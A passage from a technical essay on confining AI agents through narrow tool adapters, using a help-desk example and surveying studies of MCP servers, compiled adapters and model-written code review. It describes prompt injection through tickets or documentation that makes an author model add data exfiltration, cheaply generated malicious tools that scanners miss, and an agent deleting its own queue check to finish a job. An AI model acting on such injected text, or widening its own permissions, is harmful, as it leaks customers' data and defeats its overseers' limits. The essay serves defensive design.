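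An accurate model can also become outdated. Days after the PocketOS deletion, Railway's *Changelog #0288* (2026) announced that volumes deleted through the API would remain recoverable for 48 hours. The call is still `volumeDelete`, but a model in which the data disappears immediately is now wrong. The delay protects customers against accidents but can be a problem for anyone who has to erase data quickly. In *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), a user complained that every method of deletion reported success while the volume remained. Railway's automated reply said that nobody could shorten the 48-hour wait. An adapter for an action called "erase this data now" would no longer erase the data immediately, even though its code and proof had not changed.

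### The techniques compared on the help desk

The table shows what each technique does about five faults. It applies to a setup with one token per ticket, a check on outgoing calls that isn't given the agent's request, and a check on effects that reads the requested ticket before and after each reply.

| Fault | Token per ticket | Check on the call | Check on the effect | Table row | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
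| Comment on ticket 9020 | Blocks it | Blocks it if the rules list the queue | Detects it if the checker knows the queue | Blocks it | Rules it out |
| Reply for 7316 goes to 7318 | Blocks it | Misses it | Detects it, because 7316 has no new comment | Prevents it if the interpreter is correct | Rules it out |
| Copy of a reply goes to another server | Misses it | Blocks it | Misses it | Prevents it if the interpreter is correct | Rules it out if the specification covers all network calls |
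| Model receives a whole customer record | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it | Prevents it if the row lists only safe answers | Rules it out if the proof covers information flow |
| Reply contains "@dana" | Misses it | Misses it unless a rule covers mentions | Detects it after the first email | Prevents it if the row turns mentions off | Reveals it if the API model includes mentions |

A rule, a table row or an API model handles the mention only if its author knew about the feature. The check on the effect doesn't depend on that knowledge, because it compares the ticket with what a single reply should change. It can't undo the first email, but it is still worth adding to the other techniques.

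For a small help desk, per-ticket tokens and a short table are probably the best place to start, if the API supports such tokens. Otherwise, a check on outgoing calls can at least keep comments inside the queue. A proof is easiest to justify for the interpreter, which is small, seldom changes and handles every action. In their two case studies, Sun and colleagues found that proving protection against leaks took little more effort than an ordinary refinement proof, so a team proving the interpreter correct should also prove protection against leaks.

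## Adapters written by people or compiled from API specifications

With any of these techniques, someone has to decide what each action's call contains. A developer can write the adapter by hand, or a compiler can generate it from the API's specification. The specification, usually in OpenAPI format, is a machine-readable list of operations with their inputs, outputs and login methods. Either way, the code is finished before the agent reads any hostile text, but a compiler only partly narrows what each action can do.

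### From an API operation to a narrow action

For the help desk, a developer would go through six steps:

1. **Choose operations.** The API can read, comment on, reassign, close and delete tickets. The agent needs the first two.
2. **Fix or drop parameters.** The agent supplies a ticket and some text. The developer checks the ticket against the queue and writes `visible_to = requester` and `format = plain` into the code.
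3. **Bind a credential.** The adapter gets a token for reading and commenting, limited to the queue if the help desk offers one.
4. **Define the returned fields.** The model gets "posted", "refused" or "unknown" instead of the stored comment.
5. **Review.** A second person compares the code with the written limit.
6. **Release.** The team deploys the exact version that the reviewer read.

Each of the first four steps sets a different kind of limit. Choosing operations limits what the agent can request, but the adapter's token may still permit other operations. Fixing a parameter limits what the agent can do within an operation. Dropping a parameter does so only if the API's default is safe, which it wasn't when GitHub's server created public repositories. The credential is the only limit that still holds if the adapter's code is wrong. The returned fields limit what the model can learn and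 later repeat. Review and release add no limits, but without them the team can't know that the running code has the limits it agreed on.

Much of the remaining work only makes a tool more convenient. Clear names, better descriptions and automatic paging through long lists help a model pick the right tool and use it properly, but they don't affect what happens when it picks the wrong one.

A networked adapter also needs to authenticate its callers. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) found that 3,233 of 7,973 live servers, or 40.55%, let any client use their tools without a credential. Some may offer only public data, but if the help desk's adapter worked this way, anyone who found its address could reply to customers, however carefully the developer had done the other steps. MCP doesn't require servers to authenticate clients. *OpenPort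 Protocol* (2026) points out that such protocols often leave it to each server's developer to decide which tools are visible under which credentials and which risky changes need review.

### What the developers of official servers chose

In *From REST to MCP*, Mastouri and colleagues examined 116 servers from Anthropic's official catalogue, all with at least ten GitHub stars and a publicly documented REST API (a common kind of web API in which each call combines a method, such as GET, with an address). They left two servers unclassified because their tool lists depended on each user's settings. Of the remaining 114, 87 used the vendor's REST API for every tool and 14 used it for some, together making up 88.6%. The other 13 mostly used database connections or local applications.

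Of the 87 servers that relied entirely on REST, 80 (92%) consisted only of bare wrappers, which log in, format the request, fetch further pages and handle errors. The other seven also did things such as combining several calls, passing results through a language model, or caching and cleaning responses. None of these categories covers checking that an argument stays within a stated limit. But a wrapper that always sends `visible_to = requester` could plausibly count as bare, since it only formats a request, so the 92% figure doesn't measure how many servers set parameters to fixed values.

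Mastouri and colleagues matched 42 servers with public API specifications to find out how much of each API the servers offered. The median server covered 19% of its API's operations, and only five covered all of them. The median was 68% for APIs with at most 25 operations and 6% for those with more than 300.

The omissions weren't random. The counts of offered operations below follow from the study's percentages:

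| Kind of operation | In the 42 APIs | Offered through tools | Share offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | 3,418 | 663 | 19.4% |
| Changes something | 2,679 | 293 | 10.9% |
| Destructive | 867 | 57 | 6.6% |

Operations that change or destroy something make up 51% of the operations in the APIs but 35% of those the servers offer. The servers still offer 350 of them. On average, servers left out about 95% of the operations for managing permissions and 89% of those for managing users. Mastouri and colleagues interpret this as deliberate selection, which seems right, but the developers' motives are less clear. The developers may have wanted to keep dangerous operations away from models, or they may have thought that few people would ask an agent to edit permissions.

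The median of 19% is therefore a poor measure of confinement, because it reflects neither the limits on parameters nor the credential. A server that offers a fifth of an API may hold a key that gives access to all of it. The study records what kind of credential each server uses (an API key in 42 of the 87) but not what the credential permits, so its data can't be used to calculate the excess authority.

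Tool counts can also mislead. Most tools map to one operation, but 99 of 968 combine several. GitGuardian's `manage_incident` can assign, unassign, resolve, ignore or reopen a security incident, depending on one argument. One of GitHub's tools reads, changes or deletes a notification subscription. Merging operations leaves the model with fewer tools to choose from, but an operator who approves `manage_incident` so that an agent can assign incidents has also allowed it to ignore them. Only 23 of the 87 servers let an operator switch off individual tools.

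### Compiling a server with AutoMCP

If most servers are thin wrappers, a program can write them. Mastouri and colleagues built such a program, AutoMCP. *Making REST APIs Agent-Ready* (Mastouri, Ksontini and Kessentini, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes how it works:

1. AutoMCP reads the OpenAPI file and finds the API's base address. If the file lists several servers, it takes the first.
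2. It replaces cross-references with the definitions they point to and cleans up names.
3. It finds the declared login methods and creates a settings file with a blank space for each key or token.
4. For every operation, it writes a function that checks the inputs, adds the credential, sends the request and returns the response. It derives the tool's schema from the operation's parameters and registers the function as a tool.
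5. It saves the result as a server that is ready to run.

If the help desk published a specification, AutoMCP would turn its five operations into five tools, including one that deletes tickets. The model would set all the comment tool's arguments (`ticket`, `body`, `visible_to` and `format`). An administrator would paste a token into the settings file, and every tool would use it. The model would receive the help desk's full response.

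So the compiler skips the first, second and fourth steps of the developer's process and leaves the third to whoever fills in the settings file. It couldn't do much better from its input. An OpenAPI file has entries for parameters and responses, but none for which 40 tickets are in today's queue, and nothing in its format indicates that an @ sign in a comment sends an email.

FastMCP, a framework for building MCP servers, can generate one from an OpenAPI file, and by default it turns every endpoint into a tool. Developers can add rules that exclude some endpoints, but any endpoint the rules don't mention still becomes a tool. To allow only chosen endpoints, a developer adds a final rule that excludes everything else. A custom function can still override an exclusion, so a reviewer has to read that function as well as the rules. FastMCP's documentation advises against mirroring an API this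 way, on the grounds that models do significantly better with a curated server. The advice doesn't mention security, but a team that followed it would probably end up with fewer dangerous tools too.

### What "working" means

Mastouri and colleagues compiled servers for 77 APIs with 8,890 operations and tried 2,190 of the resulting tools. At first 1,666 worked, or 76%. The failures clustered in 18 APIs, usually because one mistake in the specification broke most or all of an API's tools:

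| Defect in the specification | APIs | Tools affected |
|---|---|---|
| Login method missing or wrong | 8 | 416 |
| Base address incomplete or malformed | 7 | 149 |
| Required header or token prefix not listed | 5 | 121 |
| Operation wrongly marked as needing no login | 2 | 24 |
| Parameter has the wrong type | 1 | 4 |

Some APIs had more than one defect, so the rows add up to more than the 524 failures.

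A repair component called SpecFix uses a language model to compare a specification with the vendor's documentation and patch the first three kinds of defect. It found 19 of the 20 defects it was meant to find, and 16 of its 19 patches were correct. After the repairs, 2,063 tools (94.2%) worked. More than half of that improvement came from two APIs. All 151 tools tested for Stripe, a payments company, and all 81 for GitHub went from failing to working. The gain is smaller when counted by API, with the share of APIs that had no failures rising from 76.6% to 87.0%.

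In the 2025 version, a tool counted as working only if it loaded in the client, the API returned a success code, and the operation did what it was supposed to do. To check the last condition for a tool that creates a task, the tester would list the tasks afterward and look for the new one. This is a sensible test for a compiler meant to make APIs usable.

Like other functional tests, though, the test doesn't check for unintended effects, so a comment that also emailed Dana would count as a success. The deletion tool would pass by deleting a ticket. A compiled help desk server could score 100% while holding a token for all 12,000 tickets and placing no limit on any parameter. A hand-written adapter that refused ticket 9020 would score lower if the tester picked that ticket. The rise from 76% to 94.2% shows that more calls succeed, which improves confinement only if someone meant to allow those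 calls.

### Repairs that change authority

Mastouri and colleagues correctly treat the defects as errors in a contract, but several of the repairs also determine whose authority a call uses or where the call goes.

GitHub's specification didn't declare a login method, so the tools compiled from it sent no credential and failed. This confined the agent very effectively, though by accident. Adding the declaration is correct, since the API does need a login, but every tool then uses whatever token is in the settings file. With Stripe, the same repair could allow real payments. Before making it, somebody should decide which tools ought to work and create a token for only those.

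SpecFix also broke ten previously working tools across three APIs because it inferred that some endpoints needed a login when they were public or needed one only under certain conditions. Mastouri and colleagues describe this as choosing the more restrictive interpretation. It does restrict who may call the endpoint, but it can also widen what the call may reach. For example, a search that returns only public records when anonymous may return private ones when sent with a token.

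Address repairs need as much care, because an adapter sends its token to whatever address the specification contains. In two of the incorrect patches, the model found no address in the documentation and filled in a standard placeholder, so the calls failed. A more plausible wrong guess could have sent the token to a stranger's server. Even a correct specification can cause trouble, because AutoMCP uses the first server listed. If a vendor lists its production system above its test system, the agent will make its changes in production.

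Even a technical repair such as correcting a parameter's type can remove a restriction on the agent's calls. GitLab's specification declared project identifiers as integers, but the live API required strings, so in 2025 the researchers corrected the type by hand. For the help desk, an integer can only select a ticket, while a string can also contain slashes and dots, which may change the address of the call unless the adapter encodes them. The person making the repair should restore the restriction with a pattern or a fixed list of allowed values.

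SpecFix records its patches as a structured list of changes, so a person can check them before compiling. A patch that adds a missing version header usually needs only a quick look, but a change to a login method, an address or a type should get the same review as a change to the adapter's code.

### Fewer tools with the same token

AutoMCP can also shrink the toolset. It labels each operation by subject and kind, then filters out categories that official servers usually omit: permissions, logins, settings, user management, and deprecated or destructive operations. This cut the total from 8,890 tools to 7,254. Merging pairs such as "list items" and "get one item" cut it to 6,768 and brought the median API from 73 tools to 49.

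The filter is meant to keep the tool list short enough for a model to handle, as its rule suggests. AutoMCP removes an operation only if all its labels are omitted categories. As described, this would keep an operation that deletes a dataset, because "destructive" is an omitted category but "data and storage" isn't. A designer concerned with confinement would want one dangerous label to be enough to remove an operation until someone asks for it back. The filter also doesn't change the settings file, so the adapter's token grants the same permissions with 49 tools as with 73.

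### What hand-written adapters cost

If compilers leave out the narrowing, a team may prefer to write its agent's adapters by hand. Nobody seems to have published measurements of how many hours it takes to write or maintain such an adapter.

The 2025 version of the AutoMCP study offers indirect evidence about upkeep from 1,164 MCP servers on GitHub. The median server had 920 lines of code and one contributor, and changed by 31 lines a month. These figures suggest that the projects are small and need little upkeep, though the slow rate of change may also mean they are neglected.

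The paper's comparison of official and compiled servers is harder to use. It concludes that official servers need orders of magnitude more code, but its largest example is Resend's server, with 704,128 lines for two endpoints. That is far more code than sending an email requires, so the count must include a great deal besides the tools. For GitHub, the official server is smaller, with 10,488 lines against 46,135 in the compiled one, which covers far more operations.

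The nearest figure in hours comes from *LLM-Powered Workflow Optimization for Multidisciplinary Software Development* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a study of a system at Volvo Group that gives apps access to the settings and signals of lorries and buses through 192 endpoints. Developers using GitHub Copilot needed about five hours per endpoint. An automated pipeline built on language models took under seven minutes, with some loss of accuracy (its F1 score, which combines missed and wrong items, was 93.7%). In the older process, a single API could take up to ten weeks from first specification to finished code. Much of that time was spent finding out what things meant, and one ambiguous signal could delay the work by days.

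Testing takes additional time. *Automating a Complete Software Test Process Using LLMs* (2025), another automotive study, reports estimates of 0.1 to 3 working days to write the tests for one API, typically about two hours.

If agent adapters took similar effort, each operation would need around seven hours. The median official REST-backed server has 18 tools, so writing it would take 126 hours, or about three working weeks. Covering all 583 operations in Stripe's specification would take one person more than two years, while the help desk's two actions would take two days. These figures are very rough, because handling a vehicle's signals is unlike handling a ticket system's operations and neither study includes a security review. But they suggest that writing adapters by hand takes a long time mainly for teams that want the whole API, which a confined agent shouldn't have.

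### Stale code and ordinary bugs

Maintenance is a stronger objection to hand-written code. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) traced 515 MCP servers through 9,273 published versions. By the latest version, developers had modified 32.5% of the original tools and dropped or replaced another 22.1%. The 32.5% includes tools whose description changed, so it overstates how often behaviour changed. In a separate test, the share of remote servers that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0% in twelve weeks. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to compatibility problems after updates.

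A server that stops working leaks nothing, but someone rushing to fix it can create a risk by giving it a broader token. Permissions also tend to accumulate. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that new features bring requests for more access, but nobody withdraws that access when a feature is removed. A compiled adapter is quicker to refresh, because the developer updates the specification and reruns the compiler, but doing so carries its own risks if the API has grown in the meantime.

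People also make mistakes, as the mismatches between tools and their descriptions have already shown. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (2026) separates faults in a server from faults in the software kit it uses, and a hand-written adapter inherits the kit's faults. Catalogues of real faults can help a team judge its tests. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) describes how developers in other fields use them to plant artificial faults and see which ones the tests catch. To find out whether its tests cover the confinement claim, the help desk's team could delete the queue check from a copy of the adapter and see whether any test fails.

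### Who should write what

The best argument for creating adapters at design time is that an injected instruction can change an action's arguments but not the code that handles them. Compiled adapters share this advantage, so it doesn't favour human authors. A human author adds knowledge of the intended limit. A developer who knows that replies must stay in the queue can write a check that enforces this, and can answer questions about it later.

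Adapters written by people benefit less from review than one might expect, because the median server has one contributor and many adapters may never have had a second reader. Compiled code is easier to review because every function follows the same template. A reviewer who has read the compiler and the specification doesn't need to read the 46,135 lines of output. But this reviewer can confirm only that each tool makes the call in the specification, which isn't the property that needs checking for `reply`.

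A compiler can sensibly write the code that builds and sends requests for a short list of operations chosen by a person. That person also writes the fixed values, the argument checks and the list of returned fields, much like a row in the interpreter's table, and obtains a matching token. Mastouri and colleagues stop their automation at about this point. They note that official servers are still much smaller than their filtered ones, and that closing the gap would probably require reasoning about what users want. For a confined agent, it also requires knowing what users must not get, which somebody at the help desk has to write down before a compiler can use it.

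## Adapters written by a separate model and reviewed

A compiler works only from the API's specification, but a language model can also read the written limit for each action and the vendor's help pages, where the vendor is most likely to explain a feature such as the @mention. A team could therefore have one model write the adapter and another use it after it has been reviewed.

### From documentation to approved code

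For the help desk, the process might look like this:

1. A person defines `reply(ticket, text)` and its limit.
2. The author model receives this definition and a saved copy of the API's documentation. It has no access to customers' tickets or to the real token.
3. It writes the adapter, the tool schema and a list of every call the adapter can make, with the effects it expects from each.
4. Automatic tests run the adapter against a test account.
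5. A reviewing model compares the code with the limit and the documentation, in a new session.
6. A person reads the code and the results, then approves that exact version.
7. The support agent can request replies through the adapter but can't change it.

A team might skip the human reviewer for an action that only reads public data, but keep both reviewers for any action that sends messages or spends money.

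### What the separation achieves

Like a compiled adapter, an adapter written by a separate model is finished before any hostile ticket arrives, so an injected instruction can't change its code. The separate model also has no ticket to resolve, so it lacks the incentive a stuck agent would have to widen what its own adapter allows in order to finish a task.

Both advantages are easy to lose. If the adapter refuses a request and an automatic repair system sends the author an error report that quotes the ticket, the attacker's text reaches the author. And if the team judges the author by how many tickets the agent resolves, a more permissive adapter will get a better score. Repair reports should contain only the name of the failed test, and the tests should penalise an effect outside the limit more than a refused reply.

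The documentation is also untrusted input, since it may include user comments or community examples that an attacker can edit. A line such as "integrations must also send each comment to this archive address" would look like an ordinary API requirement. If the model writing the adapter follows it, the adapter will send a copy of every reply to that address, so this attack does more damage than an injection in one ticket. Working from a saved copy of the official pages keeps out later edits, but somebody still has to check the saved pages.

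The same text can mislead a reviewing model, as can an instruction in one of the adapter's comments. *The End of Code Review* (2026) argues that coding agents should replace human inspection, but concedes that prompt injection exposes them to attacks that human reviewers don't face, and that no defence fully solves the problem. Removing comments before the review helps a little, but leaves the text in the code's strings.

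### How secure model-written code is

The results depend heavily on the tasks. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (Wu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) turns each of 150 real vulnerabilities into three coding tasks, in which the agent has to fill in a function, write a file or build a whole source tree. The six frontier agents tested in October produced working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the 450 tasks. The best of them, Claude Fable 5, produced code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%. No model got all three tasks right for more than 12% of the vulnerabilities.

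*Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) reports a far better result for Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5. Over five sessions on each of 48 tasks, 86.7% of its attempts were working and secure. Wu and colleagues' result is most likely lower because they started from places where somebody had already made a serious mistake. An adapter that posts comments is simpler than most of their tasks, but neither figure can be used as the probability that it is safe.

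Repeated attempts gave little protection, because six of the 48 tasks produced insecure code in all five sessions. Asking for secure code raised the share of secure attempts from 87.1% to 91.2% but lowered the share of working ones from 94.2% to 88.8%, so the share that were both rose by only 1.2 points. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found a substantial improvement from a similar instruction when GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote stand-alone web backends. Its measure also required the code to work, so code that did nothing would not have counted as secure. A security instruction takes so little effort to add that it is worth including even if the gain is small.

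In the same experiments, agents also wrote less secure backends when the neighbouring code was insecure and more secure ones when it was secure. If the help desk's existing adapters lack queue checks, the author should not receive them as examples.

These benchmarks cover known kinds of weakness. A missing queue check resembles one of them, missing authorisation. But a mention that emails Dana is a feature working as documented, so the benchmarks don't measure how often a model would overlook it.

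### How well models and people find flaws

Models are often better at finding a flaw than at avoiding it. *Broken by Default* (2026) used a solver to prove that pieces of model-written code were vulnerable, then asked the model that had written each piece to review it for security. The models flagged 70 of 89 pieces (78.7%), while the scanner CodeQL flagged none of 90. Because every piece was vulnerable, the experiment can't show how often the models would raise false alarms about sound code.

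Reviewing a whole application is harder. Vercel's *DeepsecBench* combines recall and precision into one score, and the top model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 35.58 (presumably out of 100) in a run that took over three and a half hours. The benchmark is a vendor's own, but the result supports keeping adapters short.

Comparisons with people are less direct. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) cites cases where models found new vulnerabilities in software that expert testers had already examined, but it also reports that models write less secure code than people do. In *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025), a system built on models wrote attacks to test web backends, and these exposed more insecure backends than experts' attacks did. A manual audit of 71 of the machine-written tests found that one was unsound and that tests for exhausting a server's resources were often unfair. So a model could usefully write attacks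 on the help desk's adapter, with a person checking that each one breaks a real limit.

The person who approves the code may also be overconfident. *Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (2026) cites a 2023 study in which developers with AI assistants introduced more security bugs and were more likely to believe their code was secure.

### Errors that models share

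The chance that a fault gets through review is

P(approved fault) = P(author makes it) × P(reviewer misses it | author made it).

Suppose an author model omits a necessary field in 10% of adapters, and a reviewer model generally misses 20% of missing fields. Multiplying these rates suggests that 2% of adapters would pass review with a field missing. But if the two models misread the documentation in the same way, the reviewer might miss 70% of this author's omissions, and 7% of adapters would pass review with a field missing.

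Different models make some of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. More accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when they came from different companies. A model used as a judge overrated weaker models because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given itself. A reviewing model could approve a faulty adapter for the same reason.

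*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 contest problems. On ordinary inputs, 65.9% of pairs of solutions failed the same tests significantly more often than chance would predict. On edge cases, which attackers look for, this rose to 71.8%. Voting among five solutions on each output raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When all five solutions came from one model, voting achieved only 24% of the possible gain.

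Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models had more distinctive failures, whereas Kim and colleagues found that stronger models resembled each other more. The first study measured whether models failed the same test, and the second measured whether they gave the same wrong answer. The first also used mostly small or older models, such as GPT-4.1-mini. A team can't assume that the two best models available will make a good pair.

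The overlap also varies between tasks. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), even two different kinds of automated judge made many of the same grading errors. But *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested six reviewing systems on errors planted in astrophysics papers, and found correlations of only 0.2 to 0.54 between the systems in which errors they caught.

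*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) comes closest to the help desk's situation. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten code modules, ten tutorials and ten presentation scripts, which contained 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors. One such review plus one by GPT-5.4, a different company's model, found 56.7%. That pair did not do significantly better than two GPT-5.4 reviews, so the gain may have come from using a more capable reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap model, did no better than the original model reviewing its own work.

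Song's records for the same-model reviews contain no raw model output, so the comparison needs repeating. The errors were also planted, so the experiment didn't test whether a model overlooks the mistakes it tends to make itself. Still, even the best mix of reviewers missed over 40% of the errors. The help desk should use a strong reviewer from a different developer and expect only a modest gain. *The End of Code Review* proposes requiring several agents to agree before approval, which helps only with faults that at least one of them can detect.

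### Checking effects instead of intentions

A reviewer can agree with everything the author meant to do and still approve an unsound adapter. For example, the limit, the author's notes and the code may all specify that only the requester sees a reply, but Dana still receives a copy if the reply's text mentions her.

The reviewer should begin without the author's notes or list of effects. For each call in the code, it reads the API's documentation and lists everything the call can change, send or disclose, including the effects of fields the code leaves out. It compares this list first with the limit and then with the author's list. Any effect that appears on only one of the two lists becomes a test against the live service.

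When Song withheld the original requirements from reviewers, the scores of the two weaker models rose slightly, but GPT-5.4's did not. The reviewer still needs the limit itself, because without it no reviewer could notice a missing queue check.

If the documentation doesn't mention a feature, two careful lists will omit it together. Only the live test has a chance of catching it.

### Malicious tools and the scanners that miss them

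The mistakes discussed so far by the model that writes the adapter were unintentional. An attacker who controls that model or the documentation it reads could instead make it write a tool that deliberately steals data. *MalTool* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, February 2026) showed that a model can write such tools cheaply and that scanners detect them poorly.

Their system prompts a coding model to write a tool with one of 13 malicious behaviours, such as sending files to an attacker, deleting records or encrypting the disk. It runs each tool to check that the attack works, and rejects any whose structure is too similar to an earlier one. The model then tries again with that feedback. Every model they tried, including safety-trained ones, eventually produced working tools for all 13 behaviours. The commercial models cost an average of 1.3 to 3.3 cents per tool.

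Hu and colleagues made 1,300 stand-alone malicious tools this way. They also inserted malicious functions into 5,727 real tools, at a point where the code always runs. They ran 130 of these by hand, and each one still did its advertised job while carrying out the attack, so it would have passed an ordinary functional test.

Averaged over the 13 behaviours, the scanners did as follows:

| Scanner | Stand-alone malicious tools missed | Altered real tools missed | Harmless repositories flagged |
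|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% | 99.7% | 0% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 69.8% | 63.0% | 0.6% |
| Bandit | 41.2% | 13.5% | 62.8% |
| Six scanners combined | 25.5% | 7.6% | 65.6% |

The combined scanner seems to do well on the altered tools, but it also flags about two thirds of harmless repositories, so it would have flagged many of these tools before anyone altered them. Its overall accuracy was 81.4%, while flagging every sample would have scored 86%, because 86% of the test samples were malicious.

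Cisco's scanner is more useful as an automatic check. It rarely raised false alarms, and it caught at least 93% of the stand-alone tools that sent data to a remote address, misused a credential or downloaded a program. It missed nearly all the others. The attackers' addresses in the experiment were on the local machine, which may have made some of the tools look less suspicious than real ones would.

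For the ticket adapter, a warning from a precise scanner should stop the release, but a clean result means little because the 13 behaviours don't include posting a reply on the wrong ticket. The team can rule out more by setting a requirement that only a narrow adapter could meet and enforcing it with a sandbox. For example, the sandbox could block the adapter from reading files, starting programs or contacting any address except the help desk's.

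### Thompson's compiler and a second adapter

Ken Thompson's 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust" described an attack that no review of source code can find. He altered a C compiler so that it added a secret password whenever it compiled the Unix login program. He also made it insert both alterations whenever it compiled a new copy of itself. He could then delete the alterations from the compiler's source, and every new compiler built with the old one would still contain them.

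The lecture is a good reason to include everything beneath the adapter in the trusted base. The language runtime, libraries, build system and adapter loader can all change what approved source code does. The author model shouldn't write or edit any of these, or the tests, because a careful reading of the adapter wouldn't reveal a fault hidden in them.

But few people read the machine code a compiler produces, whereas a reviewer can read all of the source code the author model writes. A model with a hidden tendency to insert back doors would have to put them in that source code, where a reviewer could see them, though they might be subtle.

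One defence against Thompson's attack rebuilds the compiler from its source, starting with an unrelated compiler, and compares the result with the original bit for bit. This works because the same source should produce the same output. But two models given the same action definition will write different programs, so comparing their text doesn't help. Nogueira and colleagues measured an average similarity of 0.55 out of 1 between C++ solutions from different models, and even solutions from the same model reached only 0.76.

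A team can instead compare the behaviour of two ticket adapters, each written separately by a different model. A test program sends both adapters the same requests, and a person reviews any difference in the calls they make. The check can continue after release if a program sends a call only when both adapters propose the same one. A back door in one adapter would then work only if the other adapter proposed an identical call.

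*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) tested how well such diversity prevents shared failures by repeating a 1986 experiment. In the original, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers write the same missile-launch program and found that the versions failed together too often for their failures to be independent. Ron and colleagues used coding agents and accepted 48 programs, written in three programming languages. Over a million inputs, at least two programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Changing the language or the agent didn't remove the overlap. Many programs made the same geometrical mistake, using the circle through three points where the task called for the smallest circle that encloses them.

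Voting among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Most of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program that caused over half of all the failures. The other 47 programs averaged about 173. A second adapter therefore protects well against one that is unusually careless or malicious, but much less against a mistake that the task makes likely. If the documentation doesn't cover mentions, both adapters will omit `format = plain`, the calls will match, and Dana will get her copy.

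### Approving the code that runs

A review is worthless if the server runs a different version of the adapter. The person's approval should therefore include a hash of the reviewed files, and the loader should run only code with that hash. Because the files could change between the check and the run, the loader has to read them once, compute the hash from that copy, and run the same copy.

The hash should cover more than the adapter's own file:

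- the tool schema and the fixed settings, including the help desk's address
- the exact versions and contents of all libraries
- the language runtime, for example by hashing the whole container image

The adapter must not download or generate code after it starts, because the hash would not cover that code. The token must be checked separately. The approval can record which permissions the reviewers assumed the token had, and the loader can check with the issuer whether the current token still matches. The hash cannot cover the help desk's server, so reviewers need rules for when a change there requires a new review.

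### A checklist for the ticket adapter

A machine can decide the following, once a person has supplied the expected answers:

- **Destination.** In a sandbox that records all traffic, the adapter contacts only the help desk's address and makes only the listed calls.
- **Ticket.** For thousands of generated requests, the ticket in the call is the one requested and is in the queue. The adapter refuses 9020, text such as `7316/../9020`, and a ticket that has just left the queue.
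- **Fields.** Every comment has `visible_to = requester` and `format = plain`, and its body equals the requested text.
- **Responses.** The testers put secret strings in every field and error message that the test API returns. The model receives only "posted", "refused" or "unknown".
- **Retries.** After a timeout at any point, the ticket has at most one new comment.
- **Live effects.** Replies with mentions, links and commands change nothing in the test account except the ticket's comments, and only the requester's mailbox receives anything.
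- **Token.** Used directly, without the adapter, the token can't close, reassign or delete a ticket, or comment outside the queue.
- **Second adapter.** A version by another developer's model makes the same calls for the same requests.
- **Test quality.** When a program deletes the queue check or a fixed field from a copy of the adapter, at least one test fails.
- **Identity.** The hash of the running code, libraries and settings equals the approved one.

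If the help desk can't issue a token restricted to the queue, the token check will fail. A person then has to decide whether to accept the excess authority or add a check on outgoing calls.

The remaining questions need a person:

- **The limit.** Is one private comment on a queued ticket really harmless, whatever its text? Should replies with addresses or account details need separate approval?
- **The queue.** Who can put a ticket on the list? If customers or the agent can, the queue check protects very little.
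- **The sources.** Which pages did the author model read, who can edit them, and does each address and field in the code also appear in the vendor's official reference?
- **Missing effects.** Has somebody who administers the help desk gone through its notification settings and automation rules, and added anything that a comment can trigger?
- **Disagreements.** Why did the author, the reviewing model or the second adapter differ, and does the answer require a change to the definition of `reply` as well as to the code?
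- **Unexplained code.** Can the reviewer give a reason for every line? If not, the author should remove the line and the tests should run again before anyone approves the hash.

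## Adapters written by the acting agent while it runs

A support agent will sometimes need to do something its adapters don't offer, such as sending one apology to every customer whose parcel is late. Waiting for a reviewed adapter takes time, so some designs let the agent write its own while it runs. By then the agent may have read a ticket from an attacker, and that ticket may have influenced the code. Whether the confinement claim still holds depends on what the code can call.

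### Combining actions and defining them

Suppose the agent writes this script and runs it in a sandbox whose only exit leads to the reviewed adapter:

```
for ticket in [7316, 7318, 7321]:
    if "late" in read(ticket):
        reply(ticket, "We are sorry that your parcel is late.")
```

If an injected instruction makes the agent add 9020 to the list, the adapter refuses that request as it would have refused it from the model. Let the script make requests *a*₁ to *a*ₙ when the help desk is in states *s*₁ to *s*ₙ. Then

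⋃ *E*(*f*(*a*ᵢ), *s*ᵢ) ⊆ ⋃ *B*(*a*ᵢ, *s*ᵢ).

As in the original confinement argument, the adapter *f* must be sound, but the script can be anything.

Suppose the agent receives the help desk's token and writes `reply` itself. Its first version may be identical to the reviewed adapter, including the queue check, but the agent can later delete that check. It might do so because a hostile ticket claims that the queue list is out of date. Even without an attacker, a supervisor might move ticket 7316 to another queue while the agent is working on it, and the quickest way to finish the job would be to remove the check. Since the agent can make *f* any program, the only remaining bound is *P*(*c*), everything the token permits. For the original token, that is 60,000 ticket-operation pairs, compared with the 80 the designers intended.

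A bad adapter also lasts longer than a bad request. If the agent saves the adapter for reuse, one hostile ticket can affect every later run.

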